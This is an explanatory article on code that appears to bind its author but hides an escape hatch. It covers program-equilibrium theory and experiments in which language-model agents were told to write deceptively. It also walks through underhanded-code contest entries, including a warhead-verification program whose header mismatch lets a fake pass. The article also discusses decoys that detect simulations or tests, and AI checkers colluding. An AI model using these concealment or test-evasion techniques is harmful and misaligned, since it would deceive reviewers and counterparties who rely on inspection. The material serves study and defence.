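# Underhanded and backdoored code that appears to implement a binding commitment

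## What does it mean to commit by publishing code?

Underhanded and backdoored commitment code appears to bind its author to a course of action but leaves the author a way out. Since the 1980s, game theorists have studied players who act through programs that the other players can read, and they have found that such programs can sustain cooperation between parties with no other reason to trust each other. Computer security researchers study how a program can come to do something its readers did not expect. Both fields are relevant when someone has to decide whether to rely on published code, which happens more often now that programs hold and pay out money and AI agents (systems that act on someone's behalf with little supervision) have begun to make agreements.

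A *commitment program* is a program that one party publishes so that others can rely on what it will do. The *counterparty* reads the program and decides whether to rely on it. A *decoy* is a commitment program that looks binding but lets its author escape the commitment.

### Giving up options

A party commits itself when it gives up options so that someone else can rely on what it will do. Having fewer options can help the party that commits. The economist Thomas Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he realized in graduate school that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". If a bargainer cannot retreat, the other side must either agree or get no deal.

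Commitment matters just as much when both sides want to cooperate. Suppose Ada offers to deliver goods to Ben next month, and Ben must turn away other suppliers now to make room for them. Once he has done so, Ada may find a better buyer or demand a higher price. Economists call this a hold-up problem, in which one party gives something up early and depends on the other's later choice to benefit from it. Ada's promise does not solve it, because she could promise just as easily if she meant to break her word. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) points out that such "cheap talk" is a particular problem with AI agents, which may have no lasting reputation to lose because people can start and stop them at will.

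*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) mentions older remedies such as legal contracts and escrow, in which a third party holds money until someone meets the agreed conditions. Both usually need a person or an institution to act correctly when the time comes.

People can read a paper contract, but somebody still has to carry it out. Code seems to remove that need. Ben can read a program before he relies on it, and once the program is running, the machine carries out each step whether or not Ada still agrees. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, traces this pair of properties to John von Neumann's early work on computer design. A program is both a set of instructions and a file that people and other programs can read and compare.

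### Programs that read each other

The standard test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. *The Undecidability of the Spatialized Prisoner's Dilemma* (Grim, 1997) gives the traditional payoffs. In the table, Ada's payoff comes first.

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
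| **Ada defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Ben cooperates, Ada gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Ben defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. She does better by defecting either way, and so does he, so they end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, meaning a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. A promise to cooperate doesn't change these payoffs.

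In an *open-source game*, each player submits a program instead of choosing a move directly. Each program receives the other program's text as input and then outputs a move. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) call this field open-source game theory and also apply it to human institutions, since one company can read another's bylaws.

Tennenholtz defined a *program equilibrium* as a set of submitted programs from which no player gains by switching to another program alone. If Ada submits program p and Ben submits program q, and U_A and U_B are their payoffs, the definition requires that

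U_A(p, q) ≥ U_A(p′, q) and U_B(p, q) ≥ U_B(p, q′)

for every other program p′ or q′ that the rules allow. The rules must exclude programs that run for ever, since a program that never stops never makes a move. Tennenholtz dealt with this by using a small programming language that has no loops.

The following program, now known as CliqueBot, is enough to change the outcome of the Prisoner's Dilemma:

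```
CliqueBot(other_program):
    if other_program == my_own_text:
        cooperate
    else:
        defect
```

Suppose both players submit CliqueBot. Each program finds that the other's text is identical to its own, so both cooperate and each player gets 3. If Ben switches to a different program, Ada's CliqueBot finds the difference and defects, and Ben gets 1 if his new program defects and 0 if it cooperates. Both are worse than 3, so he has no reason to switch, and neither does Ada. This doesn't require the players to care about each other or expect to meet again. However, *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) notes that two programs that ignore their input and always defect are still in equilibrium. Readable programs therefore add a cooperative equilibrium but don't guarantee that the players will reach it.

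The idea is older than Tennenholtz's paper. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, described the same strategy under the name MIRROR, and said in a note added before printing that R. P. McAfee had reached the result independently in an unpublished 1984 article. Howard imagined a tournament with slightly different payoffs (3, 2, 1 and 0) in which five copies of MIRROR and five programs that always defect meet each other once. Each MIRROR earns 2 points against each of the other four copies and 1 against each of the five defectors, for a total of 13. Each defector earns 1 point in every game, for a total of 9.

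A program can't check another text against its own by storing a complete copy of itself, because that copy would have to contain another copy, and so on without end. Howard solved this by writing the text in two parts. The first contains the instructions, and the second repeats them as quoted data. The program checks that the first part of the other text matches its data, and then that the second part is the same data in quoted form. Howard's working version, written in BASIC, takes 37 lines: 18 of instructions, 18 that repeat them as data, and one to mark the end.

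Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, named CliqueBot for the fact that it cooperates only with the "clique" of programs identical to itself. They call a program *unexploitable* if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. CliqueBot is unexploitable but very fragile. Howard had already seen that adding a few spaces to one line produces a program that treats its own copies the same way, but that this program and the original defect against each other. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, regard this fragility as a reason to look for programs that respond to what the opponent will do, by proving or simulating it, rather than to how its code is written.

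Tennenholtz also proved a much more general result. In any game, some program equilibrium produces a given set of payoffs if the players can reach those payoffs by choosing their moves independently, at random if they like, and if each player gets at least as much as they could when all the others try to hold that player's payoff down. The construction extends CliqueBot. Everyone submits the same text, which plays the agreed moves if all the texts match and punishes a player whose text differs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player's minimum is 1, so lopsided bargains qualify. If Ben always cooperates and Ada cooperates half the time, Ada averages 4 and Ben 1.5, and Ben cannot gain by changing his program because he would then get 1 at most.

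In the model, the program that the other side reads is by definition the program that makes the move, and nobody can change it after submission. Submitting CliqueBot is a commitment because these two features mean Ada can no longer defect against a copy. Outside the model, somebody has to build a system with both features, and the counterparty has to find out whether it has them.

### From readable text to running program

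*Source code* is the text that a programmer writes and other people can read. A processor cannot run most source code directly. A *compiler* is a program that translates source code into the low-level instructions that a processor runs, which are much harder for a person to follow.

A *smart contract* is a program that can hold and pay out money. It runs on a blockchain network, whose many computers keep a shared ledger and repeat the same steps, so the result does not depend on one owner's computer. In Chan and colleagues' simplest case, one AI agent writes a smart contract that will pay another agent under certain conditions and puts it on the blockchain, where the second agent can check it. They see the main limitation as the kinds of transaction a blockchain can carry out. Many agreements depend on facts about the outside world, such as the condition of a building, and a smart contract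 needs a reliable digital source of information to handle these.

*Underhanded code* is source code written to pass inspection while doing something its readers would reject. The flaw often looks like an honest mistake, which protects the author if a reader finds it. A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that only someone with special knowledge can use. A *trigger* is the condition that switches hidden behaviour on, such as a date, an amount or a message from a particular sender.

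An *escape hatch* is any way for the committed party to avoid the commitment expressed in the program. The term is broader than "backdoor" because it covers disclosed routes as well as hidden ones. If Ben sees a cancellation clause in Ada's program, he can ask for better terms or refuse the deal, but he can't do this in response to an escape hatch he hasn't seen.

### Software commitments between AI agents

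Researchers have begun to test commitments of this kind on AI agents, partly because written agreements alone don't seem to bind the agents. In experiments reported in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), language-model agents negotiated contracts in ordinary language and then broke them when it was convenient, losing gains from trade that keeping the contracts would have secured.

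Wyse and colleagues let agents bind themselves more firmly, through contracts that the game enforces. Two agents cross a board of 16 squares, paying for each move with a chip of the square's colour. Each starts with plenty of chips in one colour and none in the other agent's colour. In one version of the game, an agent can promise to pay for some of its partner's later moves and then fail to do so. With contracts, the agents negotiate in conversation, and a separate language model turns their agreement into a structured record that lists each square, who will pay for it and who will benefit. Both agents see the record and must accept it before it takes effect. The game then makes the payments automatically, and an agent that cannot cover a payment it owes scores zero. Wyse and colleagues found that contracts the agents negotiated could improve cooperation beyond what ordinary trading achieved.

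That is encouraging, but the software that enforced the contracts belonged to the experimenters, and neither agent could write it or tamper with it. More ambitious designs also depend on enforcement software that both sides can trust. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes one in which an agent must prove that each action respects the agreement before the action can go ahead. The problem is harder when a party to the deal supplies the program.

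### The deposit program

For example, to persuade Ben that she will deliver, Ada writes a program that holds 100 units of her money. If nobody records a delivery by day 30, the program pays Ben. Otherwise it refunds Ada.

```
 1  balance = 0;  delivered = false
 2  deposit(sender, amount):
 3      if sender is Ada and amount is 100 and balance is 0:
 4          balance = 100
 5  record_delivery(sender, day):
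 6      if sender is Recorder and day <= 30:
 7          delivered = true
 8  settle(day):
 9      if day > 30 and balance is 100:
10          balance = 0
11          if delivered:  pay(Ada, 100)
12          else:          pay(Ben, 100)
```

Lines 2 to 4 accept Ada's money. Lines 5 to 7 let one named party, the Recorder, report that the goods have arrived, and ignore reports from anyone else or after day 30. Anyone may call the last part once day 30 has passed. Line 10 sets the balance to zero before any money leaves, so a second call pays nothing. The machine that runs the program supplies the date and the sender's identity, so a caller cannot simply make them up.

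The deposit gives Ada a financial reason to deliver. Suppose that when delivery is due, delivering would cost her 60 units and earn her nothing more. Without the deposit she would save 60 by not delivering, but with it she would lose 100 to save 60, so she delivers. If the cost of delivering has risen to 130, she will prefer to forfeit the deposit, and Ben will get 100 units instead of his goods. The program therefore commits Ada to paying if she fails to deliver, but she can still choose whether to deliver.

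Ben has to decide whether to turn away his other suppliers on the strength of these twelve lines. Before he does, he must believe all of the following:

1. The text means what it seems to mean, so that the program can do nothing a careful reader would not expect.
2. The program that the machine runs matches the text that Ben read.
3. Nobody, including Ada, can change, replace or overrule the program before it has paid out.
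4. The inputs that the program receives from outside, here the date, the sender's identity and the delivery record, are true.
5. Any proof that Ada offers about the program concerns the property that Ben cares about.

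## What happens to cooperation when a decoy can pass for an honest program?

CliqueBot can sustain cooperation because Ada cannot change what her program does without changing the text that Ben's copy checks. A decoy lets her change what her program does without Ben's copy detecting the change, so she avoids punishment.

### Changes that the other side cannot see

Duclaux and colleagues study this problem with a version of the open-source game in which each program receives a belief about the other program instead of its text. The belief is a list of the programs the other player might have submitted, with a probability for each. A *transparency map* determines which belief each program gives rise to. If Ada submits program p, Ben's program receives the belief τ_B(p). Under full transparency, τ_B(p) gives probability 1 to p, and the game is the one Tennenholtz described. If τ_B(p) is the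 same for every p, it gives Ben's program no information about which program Ada submitted. Partial transparency covers the cases in between, such as when a reader can run a program but cannot see its code.

Ada has *undetectable deviations* if, for every program p that she might submit, every belief μ that her program might receive, and every move x, the rules allow some program r such that

τ_B(r) = τ_B(p), and r plays x when it receives μ.

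This means that she can replace any program with a lookalike that makes whatever move she wants.

Theorem 2.11 in the paper concerns games in which both players have undetectable deviations. In these games, the outcomes of pure program equilibria (those in which nobody picks a program at random) are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game, so publishing code doesn't change which outcomes pure equilibria can produce.

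In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation cannot be part of an equilibrium if a decoy can pass for an honest program. Suppose both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. Ada could replace her program with a lookalike that defects given the belief it will receive. Ben's program would receive the same belief as before, so it would still cooperate, and Ada would get 5. Since she gains by switching, mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. If only one program cooperates, its owner gets 0 and could get 1 by switching to a lookalike that defects. Only mutual defection remains an equilibrium.

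In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one player with undetectable deviations is enough to end cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues prove that such a player always makes a best response in a pure equilibrium, which here means defecting. Suppose Ada is that player. Ben gets 0 if his program cooperates with hers, but he could get at least 1 with a program that always defects. So both defect, even if Ben's program is perfectly transparent.

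The condition is hard to meet, however, because every program must have a lookalike. If Ben can identify even one honest program with certainty, the theorem no longer applies and cooperation may survive. Counterparties therefore need some programs that no decoy can imitate, but they don't need to understand all possible code.

Testing alone does not provide them. Duclaux and colleagues point out that if Ben sees only how a program behaves on test inputs, Ada can change its behaviour on every other input without his noticing. Suppose Ben tests the deposit program by sending delivery reports from Ada, himself and the Recorder on each of 60 days. A version that also accepts reports from a fourth account, which Ada controls, passes all 180 tests. Testing deters this kind of cheating only if the program can't distinguish real inputs from test inputs. Duclaux and colleagues compare this to the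 problem of AI systems that can tell when someone is evaluating them.

### How much transparency is enough?

Duclaux and colleagues also studied partial transparency. They gave each of eight Prisoner's Dilemma programs a noisy signal about its opponent, and measured transparency as the fraction of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes. Each program had a caution level, the minimum probability it must assign to its opponent being acceptable before it cooperates.

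Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency rose. With a caution level of 0.8 and signals based on behaviour, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population in which successful programs spread reached it. At a caution level of 0.5, the threshold was 0.14, or 0.07 if the signals were based on similarity of code. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency to cooperate.

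The exact figures depend on the eight programs and the payoffs, and none of the programs imitated another. An author who designs a decoy to give the same signal as an honest program could defeat a reader well above these thresholds. The general pattern is still useful to Ben because it suggests that cooperation can survive some doubt about who is on the other side. Duclaux and colleagues are more worried about too much cooperation, because AI agents that are supposed to check each other might collude.

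### When does a decoy pay?

Inspection usually catches some decoys and misses others. Suppose a decoy passes Ben's inspection with probability q. Suppose also that the two play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, that honest programs always pass, and that Ben cooperates with whatever passes. If he catches a decoy, both sides defect and Ada suffers no further penalty. An honest program earns her 3. A decoy earns her, on average,

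5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q,

which is more than 3 if q is greater than 1/2. On these assumptions, a reviewer who catches most decoys makes honesty the better choice.

The result depends heavily on how much Ada can gain. If her payoff for defecting against a cooperator is 50 instead of 5 and nothing else changes, a decoy earns 1 + 49q, which exceeds 3 once q is above 2/49, or about 4 percent. She would still be better off cheating if a reviewer caught 19 decoys out of 20. Programs that hold larger sums therefore need much better inspection.

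Rejecting honest programs by mistake further weakens the incentive to be honest. If Ben wrongly rejects a fifth of them, and both sides then defect, Ada averages only 2.6 by being honest. With the original payoffs, she now does better with a decoy if q is above 40 percent.

Let d be the share of decoys among the programs that pass Ben's inspection. If he cooperates with all of them, he gets 3 from each honest program and 0 from each decoy, an average of 3(1 − d). If he defects, he gets 1, provided that honest programs can read his code correctly and defect in return. He should cooperate only while d is below two thirds. This assumes that Ben has no decoy of his own. If he could defect against honest programs without their noticing, he would get 5 from each and would always prefer to defect.

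The share of decoys, d, may start below the two-thirds limit and later exceed it. Suppose that 10 authors out of 100 submit decoys and that Ben's inspection misses 60 percent of them. Then 6 decoys and 90 honest programs pass, so Ben should cooperate. But since q is above 1/2, each of the 90 honest authors would earn more with a decoy. If enough of them realize this and switch, d rises past two thirds and Ben stops cooperating with anyone.

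He can't solve this by cooperating with only a random selection of the programs that pass. Choosing half of them, for example, halves the average gain over mutual defection for honest authors and cheats alike, so whichever choice was more profitable before still is. He has to catch more decoys or make cheating less profitable.

### Programs that accept only a copy

CliqueBot cooperates only with programs whose text matches its own, so it defects against honest programs that are written differently as well as decoys. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, compared CliqueBot with four more flexible designs. Those four can all cooperate with each other, but when any of them is paired with CliqueBot, both programs defect.

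Another weakness of the design is that somebody has to write the text that both players submit. Suppose Ada drafts a long template and Ben submits it unchanged. The two texts match whatever they contain. Two copies make the same move if they receive the same inputs, so the template can favour Ada only if it uses something that differs between the players, such as their position in the game or their account. Legitimate templates often need to do this too, as when Tennenholtz's general construction gives the players different parts. If Ada hides a lopsided bargain in the template, Ben's comparison will confirm that both players submitted it, but he must still read it to find out what he agreed to.

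### Programs that ask for proof

DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", ignores how the other program is written and looks for a mathematical proof of what it will do:

```
DupocBot(other_program):
    search all proofs of at most k characters
    if one proves "other_program cooperates with DupocBot":
        cooperate
    else:
        defect
```

In the version Critch and colleagues describe, the program checks, in alphabetical order, whether each possible string of up to k characters is a valid proof. The limit k guarantees that the program eventually makes a move.

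Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if k is large enough, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members what the programs would do, around 95 percent guessed that the proof search would fail and both would defect.

The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955. Let P be any statement in a proof system such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. If the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P. Here, P is the statement that DupocBot cooperates with its copy. If P has a short enough proof, DupocBot finds it and cooperates, which makes P true. This follows from DupocBot's code, so the system can prove it. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove P.

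The argument behind the theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Call it S: "If S is provable, then the programs cooperate."

1. Suppose S is provable. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that S is provable. Combining this with S, it can prove that the programs cooperate.
2. If the system can prove that the programs cooperate, they find the proof and do so.
3. Together, these steps show that if S is provable, the programs cooperate. But that is exactly what S states, so the argument has proved S.
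4. S is therefore provable, and the programs cooperate.

DupocBot can search only up to k characters, so analyzing it requires a version of the theorem that tracks proof length. Critch and colleagues used one that relies on assumptions about how efficiently the system can check its own proofs. Duclaux and colleagues proved what they needed for a specific system and checked the whole argument with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The result holds for every k above some threshold, which they did not calculate.

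DupocBot's protection against decoys comes from *soundness*, which means that its proof system proves only true statements. If a decoy is going to defect against DupocBot, the statement that it will cooperate is false and has no proof of any length, however well its author has hidden the trigger. DupocBot defects whenever it finds no proof of cooperation, so it doesn't need a method that correctly classifies the behaviour of every program, which Rice's theorem rules out.

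Honest authors miss out on cooperation when their code is hard to analyse. Critch and colleagues note that DupocBot will not reward a program made of "spaghetti code", even if the program would have cooperated. Cooper and colleagues add that it may be impossible to prove much about the output of a large neural network. Even short programs can be hard to analyse. Duclaux and colleagues describe one that cooperates with everything except a single named opponent, and whether DupocBot can recognize its cooperation depends on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs.

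A more trusting design, CupodBot, cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Critch and colleagues calculate that if proofs are limited to 10 characters, CupodBot cooperates with a program that always defects, because the proof that it defects is too long. A limit of a billion characters is enough to prevent this. But Duclaux and colleagues proved that when CupodBot plays DupocBot, CupodBot cooperates and DupocBot defects, whatever limit they share. Much ordinary code review resembles CupodBot, since reviewers look for flaws and approve the code if they find none.

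Soundness protects Ben only if the proof is about the program he is dealing with. Duclaux and colleagues show this with a variant of DupocBot for partial transparency. It checks each program the opponent might be and cooperates if enough of the probability falls on programs it can prove will cooperate. Every proof it finds is correct, yet a decoy can exploit it, because the actual opponent may not be one of the programs that passed. A correct proof also fails to protect Ben if the machine runs something other than the published text, or if the formal description of the machine leaves out an input that the decoy uses as a trigger.

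Searching every string for a proof is also impractical, because the time it takes grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Duclaux and colleagues therefore proved what their programs would do instead of running the searches. Critch and colleagues observe that the search would end in a fraction of a second if the right proof came first, which suggests that Ada should supply the proof with her program so that Ben only has to check it.

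### Programs that run a simulation

Another way to find out what a program will do is to run it. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposed a program now known as εGroundedFairBot. It cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against εGroundedFairBot and copies the opponent's move. Oesterheld compares it to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

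If two such programs meet, the first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first, and so on. Each run has a probability ε of ending the chain by cooperating, and all the earlier runs then copy that cooperation. The chain contains 1/ε runs on average.

The value of ε can't be too high, because an opponent that always defects can exploit the unconditional cooperation. With the payoffs used here, that opponent gets 5ε + (1 − ε) on average, the same formula as for a decoy that passes inspection with probability ε. Defecting therefore gives no advantage as long as ε is at most 1/2. If the temptation payoff is 50, ε must be at most about 4 percent, and the average chain grows to about 25 runs.

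This design only has to run the program, so it works on code that nobody can read. But it fails if the opponent can tell a simulation from the real game, as any test does when a decoy can recognize its inputs. A decoy that cooperates in simulations and defects in real play gets 5 every time.

Cooper and colleagues designed a version that makes simulations harder to detect. Each program receives a sequence of random numbers and counts how many come before the first one below ε. If there are none, it moves at once. Otherwise it runs the other programs on copies of the sequence with some numbers removed from the beginning. A simulated program can't determine how many numbers were removed, so it can't determine whether it is in a simulation. This works in a model where the random numbers and the other programs' code are the only inputs. A real program that can read the date, an account balance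 or a message from its owner may have many other ways to detect a simulation.

Even a program that can't recognize a simulation may avoid punishment. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, three pirates divide 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if all cooperate. One pirate submits a program that defects with probability 3/4, using a random number that the other programs never remove. The others simulate it with their own random numbers, so its simulated move may differ from its real one. As a result, they sometimes punish it when it has cooperated and sometimes cooperate when it defects, and the cheating pirate averages more than 10 pieces. Sharing one source of random numbers among all three programs can prevent this.

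### Language models as authors and readers

For a long time, reading other people's programs didn't help much in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code, but the top three didn't use it and played at random. Language models may change this. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using them as approximate interpreters of an opponent's code, and *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tests how well language models can read and write such programs.

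Their first test, SPARC, used 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a research library. Each model read a strategy's code and predicted whether it would cooperate in all 10 rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then ran the strategies to get the correct answers. To check that the models weren't relying on descriptive names, they repeated the test with the comments and class names removed, and again with nearly all names replaced by meaningless strings. The table gives the accuracy of some of the best models. The first two are reasoning models, and the others were told to reason step by step.

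| Model | Original code | Class names hidden | Nearly all names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 86.7% | 85.9% | 83.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |

Models were significantly less accurate on strategies that involve chance, which made up 85 of the 239.

The remaining 12 percent or so includes cooperative strategies that the model wrongly distrusted, so it isn't the probability that a decoy gets through. If it were, decoys would be worthwhile when the temptation is 50 but not when it is 5. The library's programs also weren't written to fool anyone, whereas someone who writes a decoy can choose whatever kind of code readers find hardest. On the other hand, these models are well behind those of late 2026, which would probably score higher.

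In the second experiment, copies of Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other in two games, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Each match had 10 stages. At each stage, the model saw the opponent's previous program and the results so far, planned a strategy in ordinary language, and turned it into a program. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran each pairing 10 times.

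Each agent had one of three objectives. Some were told only to maximize their score, and others to maximize it as cooperatively as possible. The third group could mislead the opponent through the "logic or presentation" of their code. If these agents wanted to hide something, they were told to explain the plan privately and have the code written in a way that didn't reveal it.

Another model, GPT-4o, classified the resulting programs. The deceptive agents made the most attempts at exploitation and were the only ones to use feints (programs that seemed designed mainly to mislead) with any frequency, but they did not substantially outscore their opponents in either game. Agents of all types did best against cooperative opponents, which lost only a moderate amount to the other two types.

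One deceptive agent's plan for the Coin Game shows what a feint could involve. The agent had worked out that its opponent always followed a simple rule, so it planned to predict the opponent's next move and choose the best reply. To hide this, it asked for an unused function with a harmless name and a comment describing the program as a slightly improved version of the simple rule. The finished program contains neither. The code that predicts the opponent's move is in plain view, apart from some bland function names. The instructions for the coding step prohibited comments, so the agent could not have included the misleading one anyway.

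Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then calculated what would happen if agents with above-average scores became more common. In the Coin Game, the plain score maximizers always took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperative population and a deceptive one were both stable, so either could persist once established.

These results are weak evidence that decoys are harmless. The agents met repeatedly, so an opponent could respond to a trick at the next stage, but a decoy that controls a single large payment only has to work once. Both games had two players, and only one model wrote the programs. GPT-4o could read the private plans when it looked for feints, but nobody measured how often a feint fooled the opponent, which Ben would need to know. The researchers also guaranteed that the code each agent saw was the code that ran.

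A smaller test in the same paper used a version of CliqueBot meant to be less fragile. Pairs of DeepSeek-V3 agents independently wrote programs meant to cooperate with similar programs, even if the text wasn't identical. The programs cooperated in 85.5 percent of moves, and in 305 of the 306 cases that followed a round of mutual cooperation. But the suggested ways of judging similarity included counting how often the words "COOPERATE" and "DEFECT" appear in the opponent's code. A decoy's author could easily satisfy such a check, and the test included no decoys.

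Glass's experiment used newer models and replaced code with strategies written in ordinary English. One player reads the other's strategy, then either splits a sum of money equally or keeps it all. Claude Opus 4.6 read both texts and decided what the first player's strategy required, and Glass repeated the decisions with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. In a tournament of nine strategies, the winner shared with exactly those opponents that would share with it, and a strategy that always kept the money came last. None of the nine was a decoy, and the game leaves little room for one. A strategy does whatever the model concludes from reading it, so no separate program could behave differently from the text. The model can still misread a strategy, which hurts honest players. With a sum of 60, a strategy loses about five times as much when another player wrongly refuses to share with it as when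 it shares by mistake.

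## How can source code hide an escape from a careful reader?

Ben's first requirement is that the deposit program can't do anything a careful reader wouldn't expect. Some programming contests test whether a careful reader can be sure of this. Entrants hide a flaw in readable code, and judges look for it before reading the entrant's explanation. People who write decoys for profit rarely explain them, so the contests are some of the best evidence of how underhanded code works.

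### A program for checking warheads

In 2015 the Underhanded C Contest set a programming problem in which two countries that don't trust each other have committed to dismantling nuclear warheads. Inspectors must confirm that each warhead contains fissile material, such as plutonium, before its owner destroys it. A gamma-ray scan would confirm this, but it would also reveal secrets about the weapon's design. The countries therefore rely on a program that compares the scan with one from a genuine warhead and reports only "yes" or "no".

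The Underhanded C Contest (2015) asked entrants to write the comparison so that it reliably rejected ordinary mismatches but accepted a fake under certain conditions. The country hosting the inspection had to be able to arrange those conditions easily, and they had to be unlikely to occur by accident. Entries scored more for short, readable code and for using a standard comparison method. They also earned points if the flaw, once found, could plausibly pass as an innocent mistake.

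The following February, Scott Craver, the engineering professor who founded the contest, named Linus Åkesson the winner from more than 40 entries (*Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest*, 2016). Åkesson published the winning program, which has 66 lines in three files, in *Faking Fissile Material* (2016).

A reader of those lines sees ordinary signal processing. The program smooths each scan to remove noise, takes the differences between neighbouring points to bring out the peaks, and smooths the result again. It then treats the two scans as vectors and calculates the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 if the peaks have the same positions and relative heights, and the program requires it to reach a chosen threshold.

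The cosine ignores the overall strength of the radiation, so a warhead with only a little plutonium could get a perfect score. Åkesson points this out in the documentation and describes a safeguard that also requires the total radiation to reach a set fraction of the reference total. The safeguard makes Åkesson look conscientious, but the hidden flaw allows the same kind of cheating that the safeguard is meant to prevent.

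The flaw involves `float_t`, a name for a type of number. The program's own header, a file of shared definitions, defines `float_t` as an 8-byte number. C's standard mathematics header also defines `float_t`, by default as a 4-byte number. The two main files use different headers:

```
match.c                includes match.h     float_t has 8 bytes
spectral_contrast.c    includes math.h      float_t has 4 bytes
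```

Each file looks correct on its own. Neither includes both headers, so the compiler never finds a conflict. When the program runs, the first file prepares lists of 8-byte numbers and the second reads them as lists of 4-byte numbers. This has two effects:

1. The comparison covers only the first half of each scan, because it reads the right number of items at half the proper size.
2. Each 8-byte number turns into a distorted value and a zero. The zeros make no difference to the result. The distortion compresses large differences, so that 10 becomes about 2.6 and 1,000 becomes about 4.5.

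The second effect depends on the scan consisting of whole-number counts, which are short enough in binary to leave half of each 8-byte number as zero. Most other 8-byte numbers would have meaningless digits there. Åkesson noticed that this half would still be zero after the smoothing.

To cheat, the host country removes most of the fissile material but leaves enough to produce small peaks in the right places. It then adds something else that radiates strongly in the second half of the scan. The total radiation satisfies the safeguard, the comparison leaves out the second half, and the distortion makes the weak peaks look much like strong ones.

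No line of the program tests for this situation, so a search for suspicious conditions would find nothing. Ordinary testing is also unlikely to reveal the flaw. In the documentation, Åkesson describes a trial with 1,000 pairs of scans from matching artificial materials and 1,000 from different ones, and concludes that a threshold of 0.6 should work well in practice. None of those materials was a fake built to exploit the flaw.

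The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nuclear security non-profit, sponsored the contest. NTI's *"Underhanded C" Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies* noted that inspectors could gain confidence in hardware, for example by choosing equipment at random, but had no agreed standards for writing or reviewing the software.

### A value that defeats comparisons

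About a third of the entrants used NaN ("not a number"), the value a C program stores when a calculation has no meaningful result, such as zero divided by zero. Most calculations that include a NaN produce another NaN, and any test of whether a NaN is above or below a number comes out false.

Suppose a program's last step is to answer "no" if the score is below the threshold and "yes" otherwise. This looks equivalent to answering "yes" if the score is at or above the threshold and "no" otherwise, but the two versions differ only when the score is NaN ("not a number"). Both comparisons are false for NaN, so the first version answers "yes" and the second answers "no".

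Producing a NaN without arousing suspicion is harder. Peter Eastman's entry subtracts the normal background radiation from the scan and replaces negative results with zero. If an object never exceeds the background, every point becomes zero and the program later divides zero by zero. As Craver observes, C programmers are wary of a division without a check for zero. Michael Dunphy therefore included a check that doesn't work. It sets an error flag, but because of a missing "&" it sets only a temporary copy, so the main function never receives the warning.

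Philipp Klenze avoided an obvious division by zero. His program calculates the probability of each count with a standard formula for random events, which breaks down when a count reaches about 1,700. Klenze suggested aiming for 1,860 to allow for random variation, either by filling the fake with a short-lived radioactive substance or by hiding an X-ray device inside it. The judges admired this because bugs that depend on extreme values usually need inputs that nobody could physically produce. They left most other NaN entries off their shortlist because the missing checks were too blatant or the conditions too contrived.

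### Contests for smart contracts

The Underhanded Solidity Contests apply the same idea to programs that hold money. Solidity is the most widely used language for smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. Solidity (2024) lists four contests. The 2017 theme was initial coin offerings, in which a project raises money by selling new digital tokens. The 2020 theme was upgrade mechanisms, which let someone replace a contract's code, and the 2022 theme was decentralized exchanges, where people trade tokens through a contract. In 2024 entrants had to use transient storage, which is memory that lasts for only one transaction. *Announcing the Winners of the Underhanded Solidity Contest* (Heintel, 2020) reports 16 qualifying entries, and *Announcing the Winners of the Underhanded Solidity Contest 2022* (Heintel, 2022) reports 18 out of 19 submitted.

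The 2022 winner, Tynan Richards, wrote an exchange that seems to commit its administrator to delaying fee increases. Traders swap tokens with a pool that investors supply, and the administrator takes a fee. If the administrator schedules a higher fee, it takes effect only after seven days, so investors who object can withdraw their money first.

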